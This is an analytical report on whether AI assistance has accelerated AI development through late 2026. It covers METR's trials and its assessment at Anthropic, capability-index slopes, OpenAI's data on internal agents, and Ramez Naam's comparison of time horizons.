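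The next table converts these results into doubling times. It assumes that software research accounts for half of progress and that all of this research sped up as much as the programming did, which tends to overstate the loop's effect.

| Evidence | Speed-up of the work | Doubling time, starting from 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | 0.84 | 7.6 months |
| The same programmers' own estimate | 1.25 | 6.2 months |
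| Late 2025, returning programmers | 1.22 | 6.3 months |
| The same, at the favourable end of the interval | 1.6 | 5.4 months |
| Peng's simple exercise | 2.3 | 4.3 months |
| Needed for the observed change | 2.5 | 4.0 months |

Only the web-server exercise comes close, and no company's research consists entirely of such tasks.

### How far do these trials apply to AI companies?

Researchers at AI companies may have gained more from AI tools than the programmers in METR's first trial. Much of the researchers' code is newer, and Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large gains on small, new projects. Company researchers can also use models before release and probably had more practice with AI tools, whereas only 44% of the trial's participants had used Cursor. The trial also left out work that people would attempt only with AI, such as an extra experiment that would have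 taken too long to code by hand.

Other differences point the opposite way. The trial measured only programming, the part of research that AI was best suited to. A faster programmer still has to wait for experiments to run, so the same gain in programming would have sped up research as a whole by less.

Reports from company staff wouldn't settle the question either. The programmers in METR's trial felt 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If researchers in 2024 misjudged AI's help as badly, those who felt 1.5 times as fast could have gained nothing. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in early 2026, they recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR suspects that these answers are too high, partly because its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave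 the lowest estimates of any group.

### What the timing allows

Even if AI had made all software research 1.3 times as fast, the doubling time would have fallen only from 7 months to 6.1, which provides a fifth of the rise in pace needed to reach four months. If AI instead made the researchers themselves 1.3 times as fast, research as a whole would have been only 1.16 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, which provides about a tenth of the rise. A feedback loop could therefore have caused some of the shortening in 2024, but very probably not most of it.

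The order of events also counts against a loop. Companies did much of the research behind 2024's models in 2023 and early 2024, when the best public AI help came from models like GPT-4. The longest horizon hardly changed between March 2023 and March 2024, so AI help had barely improved in the year before the pace picked up. Researchers may have used it more as they became familiar with it, and companies had their own models before the public did, probably by a few months. But to explain the faster pace, greater use and earlier access would have to have made software research more than twice as fast, at a time when the best released models failed at most tasks that took people half an hour.

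The case for a loop is stronger by late 2025. METR's second trial suggests that AI had begun to help experienced programmers by then, so a loop could have started to speed up progress around that time.

### Why a curve can bend upward without a loop

If the doubling time keeps falling, a feedback loop is only one possible cause. Suppose that developers add skill to their models at a constant rate of one unit a month, with no help from AI. If every doubling of the horizon takes four units of skill, the doubling time stays at four months. If each doubling takes 10% less skill than the one before, it also takes 10% less time, and the line on METR's chart curves upward. A feedback loop might produce the same continuing acceleration, but in this case research has not sped up.

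Long tasks might work this way. Greenblatt argues that people need the same skills for a project of a few months as for one of a few years. But skills that suffice for a day or a week aren't enough for several months. An AI that had learned to plan, keep track of its work and recover from setbacks over several months might need to learn very little more for its horizon to grow to years.

In August 2025, Greenblatt doubted that this effect would matter much before models could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. The data still fitted a plain exponential well, and he expected AI to reach this kind of generality at longer task lengths than people do. He gave a 10 to 15% chance that the effect would halve the doubling time, to about 85 days, before that point. According to Redwood Research, he thought the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo would say 35%. METR's later estimates of 89 to 110 days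 are close to the faster pace, but they don't show what caused it. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was only about 70 minutes, so this kind of generality probably doesn't explain the shortening so far. The flat stretch in task difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes is a smaller case of the same effect.

A constant doubling time doesn't rule out a loop either. If research gets harder as fast as AI speeds it up, the two effects cancel and the doubling time stays the same. Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop, since a company can also progress quickly by spending more. He argues that researchers have to measure, over several generations of models, how much AI help raises research productivity and how quickly research gets harder.

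Most of the data needed to tell whether a feedback loop was at work is private. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. They found no public data on how much companies spend running agents, and without it nobody outside the companies can say how much research AI was doing in any given year.

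## Has AI sped up AI development since late 2025?

AI has probably sped up model development at Anthropic since late 2025, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI help accounted for most of the speedup. METR relied heavily on internal data that Anthropic did not allow it to publish. The time horizons of public models show no comparable change.

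### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

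METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable results, at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the team agreed with the conclusion.

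METR's baseline period was already fast, since the pace of Epoch AI's index had nearly doubled in April 2024. The acceleration METR describes comes on top of that one. If both estimates are right, Anthropic's models were improving nearly four times as fast in October 2026 as the leading models were before 2024. Reasoning models arrived during the baseline period, so their arrival can't explain the new acceleration.

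Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect details that might help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that the size of the speed-up was hard to state exactly.

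Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they probably didn't just find what they were looking for. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

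### Measuring the pace in AECI points

The main evidence that METR could publish is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could first use them. This puts released and unreleased models on one timeline, and it marks the point at which a model could start helping with research. METR then compared two slopes:

acceleration = (AECI points per year since October 2025) / (AECI points per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

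Anthropic's recent slope was 1.9 times its earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic made almost two years of its earlier progress in one year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous post that redraws METR's chart, gives a recent slope of about 29 points a year. That implies an earlier slope of about 15, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for all developers since September 2024.

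The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This illustrates Gregory Lewis's objection that the distance between two scores depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the data. Saturation adds to the problem, since METR notes that the best models now solve most of the questions in Anthropic's benchmarks.

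The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. With a recent pace of 29 points a year, the ratio is 1.9 if the earlier pace was 15, but would be 1.6 if it was really 18.

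### A jump at Claude Mythos or a lasting change?

The results from public models alone can be explained by a single jump from a larger model, with no change in the underlying pace. Anthropic fitted a straight line through its leading models up to Opus 4.6 and found a pace of 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a family of models larger than Opus, scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months of progress at that pace. Opus 4.7, which followed it, was only 1 point above the line, within the normal error.

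A jump like this would inflate METR's ratio. If Anthropic had kept gaining 15 points a year and also had a one-off jump of 6, it would have gained 21 points in a year, or 1.4 times the old pace. The observed pace was 29 points a year, which is 8 points higher. So a single jump could account for a little less than half of the extra progress.

Mowshowitz argues that a jump with no change of pace is ruled out because Anthropic's unreleased models continue along the steeper line. dprkay agrees but prefers a combination of a jump and a faster pace. With a jump at Mythos, the estimated slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. The estimate is 1.69 times if the change of slope starts ten weeks after Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for its help to show up in new models. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026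 and reached 2 times only recently.

In the redrawn charts, Anthropic's other, smaller models may also be catching up with Mythos. Their slope is almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. These rates can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that Anthropic trains the smaller models partly on the outputs of Mythos, which would help them only until they caught up. The error bars are also wide enough that the pattern could be noise. Still, every version that allows for a jump at Mythos keeps a lasting rise of 1.6 times or more, so the jump weakens METR's estimate but doesn't remove the acceleration.

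### Why the time horizons of public models don't show it

If AI progress accelerated, METR's time horizons should have grown faster too. Horizons have doubled at a steady rate while the index has risen steadily, so a faster rise in the index should shorten the doubling time in proportion. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 5-hour horizon in late November 2025 and the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported.

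| Pace compared with before | Doubling time | Expected horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.6 months | 50 hours |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 2.6 months | about 130 hours |
| 1.9 times (Anthropic) | 1.9 months | about 400 hours |

METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours for the best public model in November, which is shorter than even an unchanged pace of doubling would predict. But this is weak evidence against an acceleration, because METR's tests measure horizons this long poorly and the change of test suite distorts the comparison. Measuring a horizon of 130 hours would require tasks that take people weeks, and METR has few of those.

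Some of the progress might be in unreleased models, but probably not much. If Anthropic always released its models three months after its staff got them, the trend in public models would lag by three months but have the same slope. Only a growing delay, or withholding the best models, would make public progress look slower. dprkay found that two unreleased models were only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of public models with the same dates, about three weeks of progress at the new pace.

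Epoch AI's index is not limited by the shortage of long tasks, yet its pace did not change until mid-2026, though a speedup may have become visible since then. The highest score rose by 11.5 points between early June and November, or roughly 27 points a year, which is close to the slope of METR's AECI line. But this estimate uses only two models, each with a wide uncertainty interval, and Epoch AI changed its statistical method between them.

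METR's chart of time horizons also tracks the best model from any developer, so it would understate Anthropic's speedup if Anthropic sped up more than its competitors. OpenAI has published some internal data, but METR's assessment covers only Anthropic.

### How much of the change came from AI?

METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled, then without AI the other 20% of the increase would have brought Anthropic to 1.2 times the old pace. AI would therefore be making model progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

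Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that most of METR's reasons for the 80% are missing from the public version. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. The published interviews suggest how AI might have helped. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments that would have taken a day or two to code, but now test far more ideas with AI's help. AI was still mainly an assistant, and METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that this might change.

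The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause of the faster doubling at first. METR's steeper trend starts in October 2025, but by Anthropic's estimate, Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research and development in February 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic had also attributed an earlier rise in its pace to particular advances that its researchers made without much help from the models then available.

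METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is hard to reconcile with Mythos being a larger model, because larger models normally take more compute to train. To explain this, dprkay suggests that Mythos was on Anthropic's long-run trend for training compute, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it.

Hiring could also explain the speed-up. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, one named it as the biggest factor and another as one of the two biggest. But steady staff growth already contributed to the earlier pace, so hiring can explain the change only if it sped up. One researcher favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted, and the staff as a whole had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

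### The computing power behind experiments

METR's statement about training compute does not cover the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that accounting for this computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. He uses Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula, which gives research labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45.

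If AI makes research labour K times as productive, researchers have K times as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them K times as much computing power. If it does, software progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of the gain and the extra computing power for 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this split gives 44% for AI and 36% for experiment compute.

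Some evidence fits this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that one researcher told METR that only ideas and computing power, no longer code, were holding back the work. Anthropic also had money to buy more chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that its revenue was growing about tenfold a year.

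But Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, without figures for what the company did. Computing power was expensive, and a company that can't buy more has to take it from customers or training runs. Also, only growth in experiment compute beyond the old trend counts. If experiment compute rose less than a third as much as research labour, on a logarithmic scale, AI's share of their combined effect would be above 80%.

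The split also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made it more useful, neither part of the gain would have happened without AI. On that view, METR's 80% is defensible. The distinction matters more for whether a feedback loop can continue, because a loop that needs K times the computing power slows down when the company can't get that much.

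### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra argues that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of model progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more. Training compute also drives progress, so software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times because it is unclear how much of the speed-up came from AI. If researchers and experiments matter equally to better software, the researchers' speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times.

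Research also gets harder as it advances, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, AI would need to make everything researchers do perhaps 10 times as fast, though she says the figure could be much higher or lower. She compares this to researchers living ten days for each day that passes outside.

The 80% estimate lowers the requirement somewhat. If AI made model progress 1.7 times as fast and software provides half of progress, software research has to go 2.4 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers with no extra computing power have to be 4.9 times as fast (2.4^(1/0.55)) to achieve that.

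### What a rise in code output implies

Anthropic's code output offers a rough check on whether such numbers are plausible. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a note that some of his METR colleagues disagree with, Kwa considers how large the gain could be.

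Suppose that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps only with code, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. Kwa combines the researcher's speed-up U with the coding speed-up g and the ease of substitution σ in one equation for code output M:

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

When σ = 1, people keep spending the same share of their time on code, so U = M^0.5, which is 2.83 when M = 8. In Kwa's figures, the result hardly changes for other values of σ.

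| How easily code replaces other work (σ) | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code can't easily replace other work, AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce so much of it, and researchers spend the saved time on other things. A smaller speed-up is enough if code replaces other work easily, because people then write more code as it becomes worth more. The two effects almost cancel when output has risen about 7.4-fold (e²), which is close to the 8-fold rise.

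The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it was before. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with Kwa's central estimate, 1.83, would cut the rise in Anthropic's output from 8-fold to 4.4-fold. AI may also help most with low-stakes code that nobody would have written by hand, such as a display of how a project's tasks depend on each other. With both corrections, the estimated speedup for researchers is only 1.84 to 2.08 times. Help with thinking, reading and writing would raise the estimate. If AI made the non-coding half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uncorrected estimate of 2.83 would become 3.22. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5.

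His figures for earlier quarters show the change over time. The next table uses the simple case of σ = 1, counts each line at its old value, holds computing power fixed, and assumes software research provides half of model progress. The last row shows what METR's estimate for October would require.

| Period | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Researcher's speed-up | Speed-up of software research | Speed-up of model progress |
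|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Needed in October 2026 | 24 times | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

At the end of 2025, AI help would have made model progress only about 10% faster, far short of the near-doubling in pace on the AECI. This is consistent with METR's view that something else drove much of the early acceleration. By spring 2026, AI help could explain about 40% of a doubling in pace. Code output doubled about every three and a half months between late 2025 and spring 2026, and at that rate it would reach 24 times the old level in the autumn.

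So METR's attribution is possible only if AI's effect grew quickly over the summer, and the calculation leaves out anything that makes extra code less valuable. It also leaves out the months between a research result and the model that uses it, which would push AI's effect even later.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures for their own productivity. In a March 2026 survey, the median respondent said AI had multiplied their output by four. In an October emoji poll on Slack, staff estimated the gain from the most capable internal model at about 12 times on average. METR treated the Slack poll as very loose evidence, although Cotra notes that it fits her estimate of 10 times.

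People answering such questions can easily report a different quantity from the one that matters for progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a true fourfold speed-up of labour as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without them. Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that the tools were worth that much in spring 2026.

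In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys in its February risk report. It said the survey of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6 had too few participants, overly coarse answer options, and a framing that made the answers hard to interpret. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research in a catastrophic way was very low, but only because of other evidence that the model was not capable of it.

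In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, the median participant said AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. When asked about specific dates, they put the value gain at 2 times in March 2026 and expected 2.5 times a year later. So if Anthropic's poll measured speed, the gain in value could be much smaller than 12.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, supervised by people, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the level is uncertain. The steep rise fits a growing role for AI during 2026, but the percentage doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. If Claude did that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, the whole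 job would go 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be higher, because Claude also assists with work that people lead, or lower, because the work it leads still takes time.

### The risk report and the factor of two

Anthropic's policy for managing AI risks includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automating research is a plausible cause. Whether the speed-up is just below or just above twofold therefore matters to Anthropic as well as to forecasters.

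In April, Anthropic said that the acceleration due to AI was well short of a sustained doubling, and that AI helped more with engineering than with research judgement. In its August risk report, it said AI was making research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less confident in it than before because models had saturated its best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

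The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but also called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who had read METR's public assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it.

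## Do longer time horizons make AI more useful to researchers?

AI has become more useful inside AI companies as time horizons have lengthened, but more slowly and less evenly than METR's chart suggests. OpenAI's agents now finish, without help, nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them, about twice the share in March 2026. They do much worse on some core engineering work, and models still fall short of people on tasks that need judgment.

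A feedback loop depends on longer time horizons in tests making AI more useful for research. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could lengthen the horizon a great deal without helping researchers much, if most of their work has unclear goals or slow feedback. AI companies can test this directly because they can see what their own staff ask agents to do.

### How OpenAI scored its own agents

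OpenAI has published two studies of this kind. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) came out on 6 September and covers the year up to mid-August. The follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out on 18 November and looks at where agents still perform unevenly.

OpenAI studied work that its research staff had given to coding agents, rather than writing test tasks as METR does. In the September study, an AI agent acting as a classifier judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would have needed. It excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't establish, and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

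These choices make the results rougher than METR's. Nobody timed people on the tasks, and an AI judge may miss the same errors as the agent it is judging. Leaving out uncertain outcomes also biases the sample towards work with a clear result, which agents do best. However, the tasks are real research work and involve context that METR's tasks leave out.

The November study used an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

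| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's logistic formula can turn these shares into rough time horizons. If the typical task in each group lies at the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the curve through the two October points crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours, and the March curve crosses it at about 51 minutes.

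| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures come from extending it far below the shortest tasks in the data. The 50% figures are more reliable. By those figures, OpenAI's internal horizon is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported for public models in November, and it doubles every five months instead of every 3.6.

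Counting only unassisted successes understates how useful the agents are. In the September study, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who corrects an agent once and gets back six hours of work has still saved a lot of time.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is consistent with a low unassisted success rate only because the definition allows for human direction.

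### Better agents or better choices?

The rise from 23% to 46% could come partly from researchers learning what to delegate. OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures do not measure changes in capability alone.

A change in the mix of tasks could change the average success rate a lot, because success varies widely between kinds of work. According to EconoTimes, between August and mid-October agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. If researchers did only these two kinds of work, moving ten percentage points of the mix from inference code to monitoring would raise the average by 5.4 points. Moving 43 points would raise it by as much as the whole rise from 23% to 46%,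 with no improvement in the agents.

Some shift of this sort did happen. In January, agents mostly produced research and infrastructure code. By August, OpenAI saw more of every kind of work, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, one of the agents' strongest areas. But researchers were also handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. OpenAI's published figures don't show which of these opposing effects is larger. A 43-point shift in seven months would be extreme, so better models probably account for a good part of the rise.

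*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the inference result as a 75% failure rate. This is an overstatement, because the 25% success rate counts only successes without human help, and the other 75% can include tasks that a researcher and an agent finished together.

### More code and experiments, but how much more research?

OpenAI's researchers use far more AI than they did at the start of the year. In mid-August, the research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the October average at 5.7 per researcher. The median researcher used $600 worth of AI a day in August at list prices and $2,400 in October, although part of the increase may come from a move to more expensive models. According to Fortune (2026), a few people run many agents at once, while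 most use them more sparingly.

The agents' running time is a poor measure of their results, because an agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds as much running time as one that spends the night finding an improvement. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that research output has grown in proportion to running time.

Experiments are closer to research output. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, and it rose together with the use of Codex, its coding agent. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over that period, and researchers with more computing power would run more experiments even without agents. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these counts, because it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate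 to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

Agents also help with more mundane problems. Teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell, apparently without moving to another channel staffed by people. This is good evidence that agents have removed a small source of delay.

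EconoTimes reports that in a survey from the November study, the median researcher would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as well as the full team without agents, the agents make each person 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as productive. By Greenblatt's rough formula, research would then go 1.3 times as fast (1.67^0.55). The answer about computing power implies research that goes 1.2 times as fast (0.7^−0.45).

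If software research provides half of progress, these answers imply that models improve 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast as they would without agents, far below the 1.7 times that METR's assessment implies for Anthropic. The true figure may be even lower, because people usually overestimate how much AI helps them. A team facing cuts would also presumably lose its least productive members first, which would make 1.67 an overestimate. The question was hypothetical, and The Rundown AI gives the sample as only 101 people.

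The November study also tracks OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like the AECI that METR used at Anthropic, this index measures the quality of the resulting models. It can show that models are improving faster, but it can't separate the contribution of agents from that of new staff or computing power. OpenAI's figures on delegated tasks are more useful for that, despite their faults.

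### Work that needs judgment

Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. Agents at OpenAI do little of this, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output up to August. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers interviewed for the November study criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop".

METR added two tests of judgment to its November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers, who do this kind of work themselves, scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reports. Judging an argument without an answer key resembles reviewing a research proposal.

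The evaluation-design results also show improvement. METR now rates the newest models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is in tension with the finding that no design was useful, although a proposal can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to run. A doubling time can't be calculated from a change in verbal grades. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

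Epoch AI has also tested whether AI can automate AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

People's lead over AI in ideas may be shrinking, though. The OpenAI staff interviewed said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex helped generate key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

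Better ideas would still need checking. On 6 October OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. Mathematics is among the easiest subjects to check, and many of these proofs came in a form that a computer could verify. But testing a proposed change to a training method may require an expensive experiment.

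### Naam's comparison with the METR trend

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that figures from inside AI companies contradict both METR's trend and the forecasts built on it. Using OpenAI's November study and figures that Google published with its model Gemini 4 Argon, he finds that the horizons implied by benchmarks at 80% success are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's.

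To make this comparison, Naam needs a METR-style horizon for each model that OpenAI's and Google's staff were using. He estimates one from the model's ECI score. This works because the two measures have risen together, as dprkay also notes: a steady rise in ECI points corresponds to steady doubling of the horizon. In general form, the conversion is a straight line,

log2 H = a + b · ECI

where H is the horizon, and a and b come from models for which both measures exist. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, each doubling takes about 4.2 points. A model that scores 8.4 points more than another should therefore have a horizon four times as long.

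Naam also estimates that the best model available anywhere on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes derived above from the two groups of tasks.

He also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid AI progress by the AI Futures Project, would predict. For a feedback loop, the growth rate matters more than the size of the gap. If real-world horizons were always a fixed fraction of METR's, they would double just as fast, and a 33-fold gap would be a delay of five doublings, or about a year and a half at the recent pace. If the gap is widening, the benchmark trend overstates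 how fast AI is becoming useful as well as how useful it already is.

### Three objections

Naam lists three objections to his argument. The one that most affects the 80% figures is that researchers sometimes ask for things no agent could deliver, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind the request is wrong. METR removes such tasks from its suite when it finds them, but they remain in records of real work.

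Even a small share of impossible tasks can cut an 80% horizon sharply. The next table shows the effect of adding them at every length for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours on possible tasks, using the steepness β of 0.86 from METR's formula.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 53 minutes |
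| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 20% | 5.5 hours | None |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls by a factor of five, while the 50% horizon falls by only a third. If a fifth are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% success at any task length. So an internal horizon of 12 minutes may reflect impossible requests more than the agents' limits, and it doesn't mean that agents can't be trusted with longer work.

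Naam's broader argument offers part of an answer. He holds that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to score them, whereas real work is messy. An impossible request gives a researcher no help and may waste their time, so any measure of how much agents speed up research should include such requests. The objection also explains the gap better than it explains the slow growth. In the table, every horizon doubles when the agent's underlying horizon doubles, as long as the share of impossible tasks stays the same. The objection would explain the slow growth only if researchers were handing over a growing share of impossible tasks.

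Naam's use of the ECI is a weaker point in his case, because the conversion depends on a relationship between the ECI and time horizons that may not hold for the newest models. METR's 27-hour figure for November is a 50% horizon, yet it almost equals Naam's estimate for September at 80% success. An 80% horizon is usually a sixth to a quarter of a 50% horizon, so METR's figure implies an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 7 hours, or 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This range, which doesn't rely on the ECI, supports Naam's figure of 33, though only at the top end. His figure of 133 looks several times too high.

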